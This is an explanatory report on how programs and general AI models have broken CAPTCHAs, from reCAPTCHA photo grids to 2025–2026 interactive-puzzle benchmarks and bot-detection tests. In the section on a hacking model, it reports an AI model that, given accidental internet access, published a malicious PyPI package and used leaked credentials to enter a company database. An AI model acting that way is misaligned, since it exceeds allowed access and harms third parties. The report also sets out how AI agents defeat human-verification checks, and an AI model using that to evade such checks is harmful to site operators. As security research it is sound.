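Google gave photo puzzles, rather than audio ones, to sighted visitors whom its risk analysis could not clear. The best-known puzzles ask visitors to click every square that contains a bus, a crosswalk or a traffic light. Some use a grid of nine photos, and in some versions a new photo replaces each one the visitor clicks until no matches remain. Others divide a single photo into 16 squares, and the visitor picks every square the object occupies. By 2023 more than 13 million websites used this version of reCAPTCHA, according to *Dazed & Confused*.

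### A test that collects its own training data

Visitors' answers to earlier reCAPTCHA puzzles helped digitize books and make Google Maps more precise, and their answers to the photo grids may be used in a similar way. In *I Am Robot* (2016), Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis passed a few puzzles with two right picks and two wrong ones. They suggested that Google was mixing photos it had already identified with photos it was unsure about, much as it had once paired a known word with an unknown one. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer mention a suspicion that the answers help train self-driving cars, since so many puzzles show traffic. Neither group had direct evidence of what Google does with the answers.

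If the grid does work this way, its labels eventually make it useless for telling people from programs. Labels are most useful for photos that a program cannot yet identify, and a program trained on them gets better at identifying such photos until it does as well as the visitors. This had already happened with house numbers by 2014. The supply of labels was also enormous. *Dazed & Confused* estimates that people have spent 819 million hours on this version of reCAPTCHA, worth at least $6.1 billion in wages.

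Google keeps the labels, however, so its own programs benefit first. Attackers must get the same recognition ability elsewhere, and a public benchmark shows roughly how much of it is available to anyone.

### What COCO measures

The ImageNet contest measured image classification, which is naming the main object in a photo. The 16-square puzzle also requires a program to locate the object. Object detection programs do both by drawing a box around each object and naming it.

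Microsoft researchers and others introduced COCO (Common Objects in Context), the standard benchmark for object detection, in 2014. It contains 328,000 photos and 2.5 million labelled objects. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) describes its images as complex everyday scenes, with objects at unusual angles or partly hidden. *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Object Detection* (2019) gives an average of 3.5 kinds of object per photo, against 1.4 in PASCAL VOC. *Microsoft COCO* (2014) lists 91 categories, but the 2014 release left out 11, so the benchmark covers 80.

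COCO scores a program by its average precision. Suppose a set of photos contains four buses, and a program draws five boxes marked "bus", each with a confidence score. From most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. When the program finds the first and second buses, all its boxes so far are right (100% each time). When it finds the third, three of its four boxes are right (75%). It never finds the fourth, which counts as zero. The average of 100, 100, 75 and 0 is about 69%. COCO uses a slightly smoothed version of this calculation and averages the result over all 80 categories.

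A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box closely enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size placed a third of its width too far to the left has an overlap of 0.5, which older contests accepted. COCO's main score averages over ten cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95, so more precise boxes score higher.

The winner of the 2015 COCO contest, from Microsoft Research, scored 37.4%, or 59.0% when an overlap of 0.5 was enough for a detection to count as correct. Megvii, a Chinese company, won in 2017 with 52.5%. DetectoRS reached 55.7% in 2020, DINO 63.3% in 2022 and Co-DETR 66.0% in 2023, and the record was still about 66% in 2024. These scores do not show when reCAPTCHA should have failed.

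### Food before street objects

The first published attack on the photo grid came before street objects dominated it. Sivakorn and colleagues studied puzzles that showed a sample photo and nine candidates, and asked visitors to choose the candidates with similar content. Most of the puzzles showed food or pets, such as sushi, burritos, cats and dogs. Their program sent the photos to a commercial service that returns descriptive tags, and picked the photos whose tags fitted the puzzle's clue. Because Google often reused photos, the researchers also labelled 3,000 by hand. The program passed 70.78% of 2,235 live challenges, taking about 19 seconds for each. A version that used no online services passed about 42% of a smaller set.

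Google accepted an answer with one wrong photo if it included all the right ones. In 74% of puzzles exactly two photos matched, and in nearly all the others three did, so the program always picked three. Picking three photos at random would have passed about 8% of the two-match puzzles and 1% of the three-match ones, or roughly 6.5% overall. That is several times the 1% at which Bursztein and colleagues called a text CAPTCHA broken. Even if no program could recognize the objects in the photos, the puzzle could not have kept scripts out without the risk analysis behind it.

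The tolerance also raised the solver's pass rate. In a simulation on 700 puzzles, the best tagging service passed 61.2% under Google's rules but found the exact answer in 40.2%. After the researchers reported their findings, Google removed the tolerance and the sample photo, and changed its risk analysis.

Results from ImageNet and the Asirra contest had made this break clearly foreseeable before Google introduced the photo grid. InformationWeek's *Google, Facebook CAPTCHAs Beat By Bot* covered the attack in 2016, eight years before Plesner and colleagues reported a pass rate of 100%. In the 2018 conference talk *In Deep Trouble*, Polakis warned that using straightforward tasks to tell people from bots appeared to have become unrealistic.

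### From single objects to street scenes

*An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (Hossen, Tu and colleagues, 2021) reports that another group's image classifier had passed 79% of the 2018 puzzles, which showed fairly simple pictures. By 2019 Google had made the photos harder, using busy street scenes in which one bus might cover several squares and a square with a crosswalk might also contain a car.

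Image classification was no longer enough to pass most challenges. A classifier that Hossen and colleagues trained on more than 98,000 images passed 21 of 100 live challenges. Four commercial image-recognition services passed between 19% and 47%, and three commercial detection services passed between 31% and 38%.

The researchers then trained their own detectors using a fast design called YOLOv3. Their system selected every square that a detected object's box touched. It passed 656 of 788 challenges, or 83.25%, in an average of 19.9 seconds. On COCO, its main detector had an average precision of 57.4% at an overlap of 0.5, slightly below the 2015 contest winner's 59.0%. Detectors were therefore accurate enough four years before this attack, although the 2015 winner combined several large networks and the 2019 system ran on a single consumer graphics card.

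A detector scoring 57% on COCO could pass 83% of challenges because the puzzles require less than the benchmark does. Missing small and half-hidden objects lowers a COCO score, whereas a reCAPTCHA solver only has to mark the right squares. If two overlapping cars fill the same squares, finding one may be enough. The puzzle also names the object to look for, and an inaccurate box can still cover the right squares. But no formula like aⁿ converts average precision into a pass rate. An operator reading COCO scores in 2015 could have foreseen that pass rates would rise, but would have had to run a detector on the actual puzzles to learn the rate.

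Google also added noise to some photos. In 52 very noisy ones, the original detectors found 114 of 203 target objects. After Hossen and colleagues retrained the detectors on artificially degraded photos and 500 noisy ones from reCAPTCHA, the detectors found 167. The researchers told Google about the attack in August 2019 and, as of March 2020, had seen no change that prevented it.

### Whether the shared objects fell first

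The 10,385 challenges that Hossen and colleagues collected in 2019 covered only 19 kinds of object. Eight were COCO categories: bicycles, boats, buses, cars, fire hydrants, motorcycles, parking meters and traffic lights. The others included crosswalks, stairs, chimneys, bridges and palm trees. Of the five most common objects, only crosswalks were not in COCO.

Google could not have kept attackers out by asking only for objects missing from the COCO benchmark, such as crosswalks and chimneys, because attackers could train their own detectors for them. In the same study, Hossen and colleagues collected and labelled about 6,900 images of the missing objects and trained a second detector on them in two days. Its average precision was 51.8% on its own test images, compared with 57.4% for the COCO detector, though scores on different test sets are only roughly comparable.

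The benchmark did matter to attackers who wanted to avoid labelling images. For the 16-square puzzles, Plesner and colleagues used a free detector that could already recognise nine of the 13 kinds of object in use. When one of the other four came up, their program skipped the puzzle and got another, which slowed it but did not stop it.

Later results distinguish how difficult an object is from whether it appears in COCO. *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) tested OWLv2, a free model that looks for any object a user names, on 338 of the 16-square puzzles. The table shows how often it marked exactly the right squares for objects with more than 20 puzzles.

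| Object | In COCO | Puzzles | Solved exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | Yes | 33 | 72.7% |
| Traffic lights | Yes | 49 | 65.3% |
| Stairs | No | 21 | 61.9% |
| Motorcycles | Yes | 132 | 35.6% |
| Bicycles | Yes | 68 | 35.3% |
| Crosswalks | No | 24 | 0% |

The model did far better on stairs, which COCO lacks, than on bicycles, which COCO includes. It failed completely on crosswalks, which Sivakorn and Gottlieb attribute to crosswalks being flat patterns on the ground. A designer could not have picked safe objects from COCO's category list, and even crosswalks were safe only from attackers unwilling to label photos.

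### What 100% counted

Plesner and colleagues reported in 2024 that their program solved 100% of reCAPTCHA's image challenges. They compared this with 68% to 71% for earlier work, but the two figures measure different things.

The earlier studies counted how many challenges a program passed. Plesner and colleagues ran their program 100 times on Google's demonstration page and counted a run as a success if the program got through, however many puzzles that took. In one set-up it needed 19 puzzles on average and 91 in one run, but its success rate was still 100%.

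Unlimited retries greatly raise the chance of success. If attempts were independent, the 2016 program, which passed 70.78% of the time, would have had a 99.3% chance of at least one success in four attempts, and the 83.25% system would have had a 99.5% chance in three. Plesner and colleagues cite the latter system as an important earlier study but leave its 83% out of their comparison, which makes the improvement look larger.

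They trained their program's classifier for the nine-photo grids on about 14,000 labelled images. It correctly identified which of 13 kinds of object a photo showed 82.4% of the time.

They then varied how the program behaved, while its image recognition stayed the same.

| Set-up | Mean puzzles per pass | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Changing network address, no mouse movement | 19.2 | 13 |
| With humanlike mouse movement | 8.4 | 5 |
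| With a real user's cookies and browsing history as well | 2.7 | 2 |
| A person, in the same set-up as the row above | 3.5 | 2 |

When its network address stayed the same, the program got through about 20 runs and then stalled, failing to pass after roughly 200 puzzles. Behavior and history together cut the average number of puzzles by a factor of seven, without any improvement in recognizing buses.

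The comparison with people included only one person, and the difference between 2.7 and 3.5 puzzles could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). Google also gave the person and the program different mixtures of puzzles, and the person got mostly grids whose photos refresh. Needing several puzzles does not show that either was bad at them, since reCAPTCHA often gives another puzzle after a correct answer.

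The 2024 study made an attack easier by showing that outsiders could pass the test every time with publicly available software. Google could presumably solve the test already.

### People and published solvers

A solver can defeat a CAPTCHA without being perfect if people also make mistakes. Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of several kinds and compared the results with the best published attacks. On reCAPTCHA's photo puzzles, people were right 81% of the time and took 15 to 26 seconds on average, depending on the set-up. The published solver was right 85% of the time and took 17.5 seconds. On hCaptcha, a rival service with similar puzzles, people were right 71% to 81% of the time and took 18 to 32 seconds. The published solver was right 98% of the time and took 14.9 seconds.

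The reCAPTCHA comparison makes the solver's lead over humans look larger than it is. The solver figures come from Hossen and colleagues and match their result for puzzles in which the photos stay fixed. On puzzles with refreshing photos, the same system passed 71% and took 43.5 seconds. Its overall pass rate was 83%, about two points above the human rate.

The human times are also uncertain. Google does not tell websites which visitors it shows photo puzzles, so Searles and colleagues assumed that the slowest times were for photo puzzles. Anyone who solved a photo puzzle quickly would have been counted in the checkbox group, which would make people look slower at photos than they were. Even with these corrections, people had no clear advantage in speed or accuracy.

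### The half without a public score

Google's risk analysis determines whether a visitor sees a puzzle, how hard it is and how many more follow. COCO doesn't measure these factors, and published studies show how much the risk analysis changes the outcome.

In 2016 an attacker could often avoid the photos. Sivakorn and colleagues found that a browser carrying a Google tracking cookie more than a week old usually got through with one click, even if nobody had browsed with it. They collected more than 52,000 passes a day from a single network address. Neither unnatural mouse movements nor the signal that identifies a browser as automated made a difference.

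Google's checks had improved by 2020. Hossen and colleagues' detector had a pass rate of 32% when run through Selenium, a common tool for controlling browsers, compared with 83% through a different tool. With Selenium, Google rejected many answers that were probably correct and blocked 12 of 100 requests. By 2024 Plesner and colleagues were passing every run with Selenium, and mouse movement now mattered a great deal. Scores on the photo-recognition benchmark rose steadily over these eight years, while the penalty for using Selenium went from none to severe to manageable.

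Sivakorn and Gottlieb measured the whole system in 2026, using free models with no special training and browsers with no history. Their program exactly solved 58% of the nine-photo grids and 43.5% of the 16-square grids. The nine-photo result corresponds to judging about 94% of single photos correctly. The program still passed 92.6% of 500 live sessions because it could try up to 20 puzzles in each, and it needed about six puzzles per pass.

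They attribute the failed sessions to continued suspicion from the risk analysis, since these sessions typically ran to the 20-puzzle limit. Recognition errors probably contributed too. The program was worse at 16-square puzzles, and sessions with mostly those puzzles succeeded about 86% to 88% of the time, compared with 99.5% for sessions with only nine-photo grids. The lower rate could also be because Google gives 16-square puzzles to visitors it already distrusts, and an outsider cannot tell these explanations apart.

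Websites that use reCAPTCHA are not much better informed. They can choose a security level, but Hossen and colleagues passed 82% of challenges at the easiest setting, 78% at the middle one and 84% at the strictest, with 50 attempts at each. In 2018 Google released a version that shows no puzzle and gives each visitor a score between 0 and 1, though many sites still fall back on the photo grid when the score is low. *Dazed & Confused* reports that Google's legal team refused the researchers' request for large-scale data on how reCAPTCHA performs.

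## 2023 to 2026: general AI models and interactive puzzles

Until about 2023, an attacker facing a new kind of CAPTCHA usually had to collect and label examples before a program could solve it, as Chellapilla and Simard did for distorted text and Hossen and colleagues did for street photos. Vision-language models are general AI models that take images and text and answer in text. Given a screenshot of a puzzle and its instructions, they can attempt a type that nobody has trained them to solve. OpenAI's GPT-4V, released in 2023, was an early example.

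Von Ahn and colleagues planned to switch to a new problem whenever programs solved the old one. Switching delays attackers only if they then have to build a new solver, and general models could make that unnecessary.

Many operators had already switched to interactive puzzles, in which the visitor slides a piece into a gap, turns a picture until it lines up, matches objects or clicks icons in a set order. Specialized programs could solve some of these too. *CAPTURE* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) cites an attack that used an object detector to solve five common sliding puzzles more than 87.5% of the time.

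The first solvers built on general models were slower, but they didn't need training on the puzzles. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) describes two. Oedipus had a general model work through each puzzle in small steps. It passed 63.5% of reasoning puzzles on average and took more than 100 seconds for each. Halligan, which Xiwen Teoh and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, had OpenAI's GPT-4o search through possible actions. It passed 60.7% of challenges across 26 types, with a median time of 21.8 seconds. Each solution cost 2.4 cents, a little more than paying a person, which costs 0.5 to 2 cents per challenge according to *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

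### Benchmarks made of CAPTCHAs

Since 2025 researchers have published benchmarks made up of CAPTCHAs, so a model's score is itself a pass rate. Forecasters of the earlier breaks had to estimate a pass rate from scores on digits, photos or telephone calls.

*Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025) contains 225 puzzles of 20 types on live web pages. People solved 93.3% of them, and the best AI agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40%.

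Two larger efforts followed in December 2025. Wang and colleagues gave seven models 378 puzzles of 18 types from the same collection. The models only had to return an answer, such as a tile number, a total or the position of a click, without operating a web page. GPT-5 did best, with 60.7%. Zhang and Zhou collected 61,464 real challenges of 25 types from 31 CAPTCHA vendors and found that current models did poorly. Cropping the picture and having the model reread the instructions and describe what it saw improved the results by up to 69%, so some of the failures came from how the researchers had presented the puzzles.

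MCA-Bench, published in 2026, covers 20 CAPTCHA types but provides less evidence about general models. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that MCA-Bench trained a separate add-on for each type and checked the predicted answers without carrying them out in a browser.

In June 2026, *HLL* (Song, Su et al.) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle in a simulated browser. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, at 90.0%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 73.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 70.0%. Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed only 35.4%.

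In September, Zhang and colleagues published 4,000 new test puzzles of the same 20 types as Open CaptchaWorld. In November, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) published *TuringSpace*, which has 125 spatial tasks such as moving a sofa around a corner, because they considered the existing CAPTCHA benchmarks largely solved.

| Date | Test | Puzzles | People | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
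| May 2025 | Open CaptchaWorld | 20 types | 93.3% | o3, 40% |
| 2025 | Halligan | 26 types | | GPT-4o, 60.7% |
| December 2025 | COGNITION | 18 types | | GPT-5, 60.7% |
| June 2026 | HLL | 10 types | | Claude Opus 4.6, 90.0% |
| September 2026 | CaptchaArena | 20 types | 94.1% | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 69.2% |
| November 2026 | TuringSpace | 125 spatial tasks | 94.1% | GPT-6 Astra, 74.1% |

(The repeated 60.7% and 94.1% are coincidences.)

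The rows do not form a single trend line, because the puzzles and the way the models answered both changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results illustrate the effect of the second change. It got 57.1% right when Wang and colleagues asked it only for answers. In *CaptchaAgent* (2026), it had to operate the web pages of Open CaptchaWorld, and it passed 46.8% with extra tools for finding and checking targets. Browser agents without those tools scored 21 to 26 points lower than the versions with them.

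The new benchmarks directly measured the ability to solve CAPTCHAs, but they came too late to warn operators about CAPTCHAs in general. The first published score on Open CaptchaWorld was already 40 times the 1% at which Bursztein and colleagues had called a text CAPTCHA broken. Some readers were also slow to take in newer results. *CaptchaMind* (May 2026) still put the strongest agents at about 40%. The benchmarks were more useful for individual puzzle types that models still failed.

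### Six hard puzzles

Wang and colleagues sorted their 18 CAPTCHA types by how often the average model passed. Eleven were above 40%, which they called broken, and one was borderline. The other six were below 20%, even after they rewrote the instructions to help the models. In these six, the solver had to rotate a picture, click icons in order, place a dot at the end of a path, pick the largest region, add up dice, or mark every square containing an object.

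They expected models to solve rotation puzzles soon, because two worked examples raised GPT-5's pass rate on them from 0% to 50%. They attributed the difficulty of the other five to "deeper structural limitations" in current models. When they changed an easy animal-picking puzzle to require precise clicking and counting, the best models' pass rate fell from over 95% to 0%.

CaptchaArena includes all six types, so its results are a rough test of that forecast. The general models in the table are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The last column shows results for a much smaller model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the puzzles.

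| Puzzle | People | Best general model | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a dot at the end of a path | 100% | 88.5% | 20.1% |
| Click icons in order | 97.5% | 81.5% | 90.1% |
| Rotate to match | 100% | 70.0% | 94.5% |
| Pick the largest region | 97.5% | 37.5% | 60.6% |
| Add up dice | 83.0% | 22.5% | 7.3% |
| Mark every square with the object | 73.5% | 12.5% | 10.4% |

Wang and colleagues were right about rotation, but GPT-5.4 had a pass rate above 80% on two of the five types they considered structurally hard. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had clicked icons in the right order 10% of the time. OpenAI documented GPT-5.4 seven months later, in March 2026.

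Some of that gain may come from how the models were tested. Zhang and colleagues made new pictures, and their models could look at the page again after every action. Wang and colleagues used only about 21 puzzles per type, so their rates are rough. Even so, a designer who read COGNITION and chose precise clicking as a defense would have had little time to benefit from it.

Counting and marking every square were better choices only in comparison with the other puzzles. A program that passes 12.5% of the time far exceeds an operator's 1% limit, and with three tries it would get through about a third of the time. These puzzles are also hard for people, who passed the two types 83.0% and 73.5% of the time.

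### A hacking model meets an odd-one-out puzzle

In September 2026, Anthropic described an incident involving Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models. The model was supposed to have no internet access during a security exercise, but a faulty set-up left it connected. It needed an account to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It eventually registered one and published three versions of the package. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

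The sign-up page drew attention because a CAPTCHA there had stumped the model, as Capelouto (2026) reported in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*. Dellinger (2026), in *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs*, credited the discovery to Colin Fraser, a data scientist who had read the transcript. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted an account of the episode in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026). The model had to pick the shape that did not match the others, but it went over the same pictures repeatedly until the puzzle expired.

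InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), a more detailed account in Ukrainian, says that the model read the distorted text without trouble, although Dellinger joked that it could not read squiggly letters. It struggled with hCaptcha puzzles that asked for the odd animal out, such as one of two nearly identical crocodiles. According to InternetUA, it learned to solve these too, but it reasoned for more than two minutes per puzzle, and by then the site no longer accepted the answer. It got through after it began deciding faster.

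The episode is weak evidence that CAPTCHAs still work, partly because it is one run of one model. The puzzles took up hundreds of pages of a 1,022-page transcript. That much work would hinder a spammer who wants thousands of accounts, but an attacker who needs only one could wait. Schneier noted unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had cleared all 48 levels of a game made of CAPTCHA-like puzzles, and wrote that it was hard to know what to believe.

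### Why mathematics and coding scores were a poor guide

Tests of mathematics and coding mostly check written answers, but a model can fail an interactive puzzle even when it can state the right answer in words. A model that can break into a company's database may therefore fail a puzzle that asks it to pick out a crocodile.

One obstacle is turning a description into a position on the screen. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to place a dot at the end of a car's route. It correctly described how to follow the route, then clicked more than 700 pixels away. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports similar behavior in a study from Bern University of Applied Sciences. A model asked to click the one colored ring with a gap correctly described a cyan ring in the lower center of the picture, but could not give coordinates accurate enough to hit it.

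Models also fail because they misread the image. In one dice puzzle, GPT-5 answered 92 when the correct total was 69. It had read the six panels as 15, 11, 17, 11, 16 and 22, which do add up to 92, so the error came from reading the dice rather than from arithmetic. Ding, Zhai and colleagues likewise found that most failures of the strongest models on their spatial tasks came from misreading the screenshot. Longer reasoning does not reliably fix this. Among the openly available models, it rarely corrected an early mistake, and the models often invented evidence to support the mistake.

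Developers of AI agents also had little reason to work on CAPTCHAs. Zhang and colleagues point out that one well-known benchmark for web agents excluded every site protected by a CAPTCHA, and another used its own copies of websites. Agents could therefore beat the published scores without encountering a CAPTCHA. Researchers had similarly neglected the task of telling cats from dogs before Asirra.

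Training on puzzles raised pass rates, which suggests that models had failed largely for lack of practice. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that had passed 11.4% of their puzzles. Larger versions had done no better. The small model had often failed to press the submit button, submitting an answer in only about a fifth of its attempts. After training, it passed 71.7%, slightly more than Gemini 3.5 Flash. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), similar training raised another open model from 39.3% to 84.2% on seven types of puzzle.

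A more capable model can even score lower than a weaker one on the same puzzle benchmark. GPT-5.4 passed 49.4% of the CaptchaArena puzzles, while Claude Sonnet 4, which was ten months older, passed 55.6%. On one puzzle type, which accepts a click anywhere outside a forbidden region, the untrained small model passed 93.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 passed 23.0%.

### New puzzles against old solvers

Switching to a new puzzle still works against a solver trained on the old ones. The open model that reached 84.2% on its own seven puzzle types passed only 1.6% of the tasks in TuringSpace. Zhang and colleagues' trained model passed 71.7% of their own puzzles but only 20.0% of those in Halligan's collection.

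The TuringSpace tasks work much less well against the strongest general models. GPT-6 Astra passed 74.1% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 65.3%. OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained these models on similar puzzles, so the models might do worse on entirely unfamiliar ones. Still, a designer who replaced an older CAPTCHA with these new tasks would have found that programs could already solve most of them.

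A program that generates puzzles can also generate data for training models to solve them. Ding, Zhai and colleagues wrote a program for each of their 125 tasks that can produce any number of new versions, with solutions. Training on 55,000 recorded solutions raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 1.6% to 33.1%. That is still far below human performance, but slightly above the 32.0% scored by Kimi K3, the best openly available general model they tested.

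A general model can also call a simpler program to solve the puzzle. The Bern researchers wrote a script that solves a rotation puzzle in 0.006 seconds with techniques that long predate modern AI, and it solved all ten of their test puzzles. GPT-4o and Grok each solved one without the script, about what guessing among the eight possible positions would give. When the researchers let them call the script, both solved all ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved seven unaided. With the script, it sometimes rejected the script's answer and got two puzzles wrong.

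Wang and colleagues were probably wrong to treat a model's visual ability as an upper limit on what an agent built around it can do. Rotation puzzles of this kind could be solved without general AI, and a benchmark of general models would have led the puzzles' operators to think they were more secure than they were.

### What had fallen by late 2026

Models have most clearly caught up on distorted text. Four of the five leading models in HLL read every text puzzle correctly, and the fifth read 97.75%. Claude Opus 4.6 passed at least 96% of the sliding, jigsaw, tile-restoring and picture-picking puzzles. Models have also largely caught up on matching, simple counting and picking a seat by its row and column. Salman and Bicakci's combination of a detector and an open model correctly identified 85.4% of pictures across 16 classes of street object, though this is accuracy per picture, not a pass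 rate.

In CaptchaArena, at least one tested system scored within ten percentage points of people on 14 of the 20 puzzle types. An attacker who used the best system for each type would pass about 80% of the puzzles, compared with 94.1% for people. That estimate is slightly high because the best systems are picked after their scores are known.

Results on sliding puzzles were mixed. The best system in CaptchaArena passed 43.9% of them on the first try, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98.25% of HLL's version. Differences in precision requirements may explain the gap, and Zhang and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 4.6. Their own model passed 91.0% within five tries, so it could solve most of the puzzles but often needed more than one try.

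The gap between people and AI models remains widest on puzzles that require careful counting in a cluttered picture, marking every part of an object, or following things that move. In one TuringSpace category, the solver steps through up to 16 frames and tracks or predicts movement. People passed 94.7% of these tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 52.0%. The gap had nearly closed on tasks where the solver moves an object, sees the result and corrects it, with Astra passing 85.3% and people 93.3%. Ding, Zhai and colleagues also found that people and Astra each solved 80% of these tasks in all three versions.

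On the 20 puzzle types in Open CaptchaWorld, the gap between people and the best general model fell from 53 percentage points in May 2025 to 25 in September 2026. Some of that drop probably comes from better controls for clicking and dragging, since Zhang and colleagues say the browser software used for the 2025 scores could not handle some types. In November, the gap was 20 points on puzzles that researchers designed to be hard for the latest models. People may also do worse outside a laboratory. The human score in CaptchaArena comes from two annotators, and the much larger group that Searles and colleagues tested did worse on photo puzzles.

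### Judging the visitor instead

As the puzzles become easier to break, CAPTCHAs depend more on risk analysis. Song and colleagues tested a simple version that accepted an answer only if the recorded clicks and drags matched how a person would solve the puzzle, which lowered the models' scores further. Some sites cannot use such checks. The rotation puzzles in the Bern study came from sites whose visitors turn off JavaScript to avoid tracking, which also prevents the sites from recording mouse movements.

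Most of the direct evidence on how well these checks catch AI agents comes from companies that sell them. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares the company's own product, Proof of Human, with four rivals, including Google's reCAPTCHA v3. It tested each system on 150 automated sessions of tasks such as filling in forms and answering surveys. Proof of Human caught more than 86% of the sessions, while the lowest-scoring rival caught 33%. Systems that used behavior as well as device data did better than those that relied mainly on device and network data. In one example, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent got past reCAPTCHA v3 while filling in a sign-up form, but Roundtable detected it from its behavior.

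These totals are a limited measure of how well the systems detect AI agents, because only a third of the sessions used them. The rest used simple scripts or browser automation tools. Proof of Human may have caught as few as 29 of the 50 AI agent sessions (58%), if it caught all 100 of the others. A system that caught only the simple scripts would have scored 33% overall.

hCaptcha's result is also hard to interpret. It shows a puzzle to visitors it suspects, and Roundtable counted such a visitor as caught unless the agent solved the puzzle. Many agents refused to try, but most of those that tried solved it easily. An attacker would simply choose a model that does not refuse.

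Roundtable tested agents in their default form, so its test did not include attackers trying to avoid detection. *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) covers a test that did, run by Resemble AI, which also sells a detection tool. Six existing tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of the disguised agents, and Resemble AI's own tool caught at least 98.8%. Rijo points out that these figures come without a sample size. Neither company reported how often its product mistook people for programs, and a tool that flagged every visitor would have scored 100% on both tests.

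## Why steady progress produced breaks that looked sudden

Press reports tended to describe these breaks as surprises, although researchers had been working on machine reading, listening and object recognition for decades. The breaks may have seemed sudden only because of how people scored CAPTCHAs and how late the public heard the results. The dates for each family allow a partial check of this explanation. In this table, a warning counts only if someone published it before the break with that kind of test in mind.

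| Family | First relevant benchmark | First published warning | First demonstrated break | Wide press coverage | Operator's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted words (Yahoo) | MNIST, 1998 | None | November 2002 | November 2002 | August 2004 |
| Spoken digits (reCAPTCHA) | Spoken digits and Switchboard, 1997 | None | 2008 | 2012 | May 2012 |
| Cats and dogs (Asirra) | PASCAL VOC, 2005 | None | March 2008 | October 2013 | October 2014 (closed) |
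| Crowded letters (reCAPTCHA) | SVHN, 2011 | 2005 | 2010 or 2011 | October 2013 | October 2013 |
| Photo grids (reCAPTCHA) | ImageNet, 2010 | None | 2016 | 2016 | 2016 |
| Interactive puzzles | Open CaptchaWorld, 2025 | None | 2025 or earlier | September 2026, of a failure | None on record |

(The last column gives the first major change on record, whether or not the break caused it. Operators also adjust their tests quietly.)

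The time from the first relevant benchmark to the break was about four years for Yahoo's words, eleven for spoken digits, three for Asirra and six for the photo grids. Crowded letters were broken at about the time their benchmark appeared, and specialized programs were solving sliding puzzles before anyone had built a benchmark of interactive puzzles. The age of a benchmark is therefore almost useless for estimating when a break will come.

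Press coverage was equally irregular. InformationWeek described the photo-grid attack a month after the researchers presented it, and also reported an 83.5% pass rate on Facebook's own photo test. Coverage of Asirra's break came five and a half years later, with the Kaggle contest, when BigDATAwire (2013) wrote that an accuracy of 82.7% was enough to make the test obsolete. Operators took from a few months to six and a half years to make a major change.

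### Twelve photos at a time

Asirra has the longest series of scores on one task, so it best shows the effect of all-or-nothing scoring. The table converts each accuracy to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. This scale suits accuracies close to 100%, where a gain of one percentage point can halve the remaining errors.

| Date | Photos labelled correctly | Right answers per wrong one | Log-odds | Pass rate on 12 photos |
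|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | 56.9% | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| March 2008 | 82.7% | 4.8 | 1.6 | 10% |
| Mid-2012 | 92.9% | 13 | 2.6 | 41% |
| February 2014 | 98.9% | 90 | 4.5 | 88% |

The log-odds rose in fairly similar steps of 1.3, 1.0 and 1.9 from one result to the next, while the pass rate went from almost zero to 88%. One more percentage point of accuracy would have added about 0.03 points to the first program's pass rate and about 11 points to the last one's, so compounding accounts for much of the apparent jump.

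Progress was still uneven over time. The three steps took about five months, just over four years and 20 months, so the log-odds rose by about 3.1 a year in the first step, 0.24 in the second and 1.2 in the third.

### Drawing a line through Asirra's scores

An operator could not have forecast Asirra's break by extending a straight line through the log-odds. In October 2007 there was only one score, which is too few to fit a line. The second score, Golle's, was already the break, with a 10% pass rate. An operator could therefore have used the trend to date only the later stages of Asirra's decline.

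A line through the first two scores predicts that programs would mislabel fewer than one photo in a million by mid-2012, but they mislabeled one in 14. The same line predicts the 98.9% accuracy for March 2009, almost five years too early.

Adding the third score gives a much flatter line. It predicts 96.3% accuracy in February 2014, which implies a pass rate of 64%, compared with the actual 88%. This prediction is very uncertain. Its 50% prediction interval runs from 87% to 99% accuracy, or from a 19% to an 89% pass rate. The 80% interval runs from 28% accuracy, far worse than guessing, to 99.9%.

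This line reaches 98.9% in 2017, three years too late. A forecaster who dropped the designers' score as unrepresentative and used only the second and third scores would have predicted 2020.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because they assume the scores measure one thing improving over time. The first rise mostly reflects Golle's effort. His methods were already standard, so an attacker could probably have passed 10% of challenges on the day Asirra opened.

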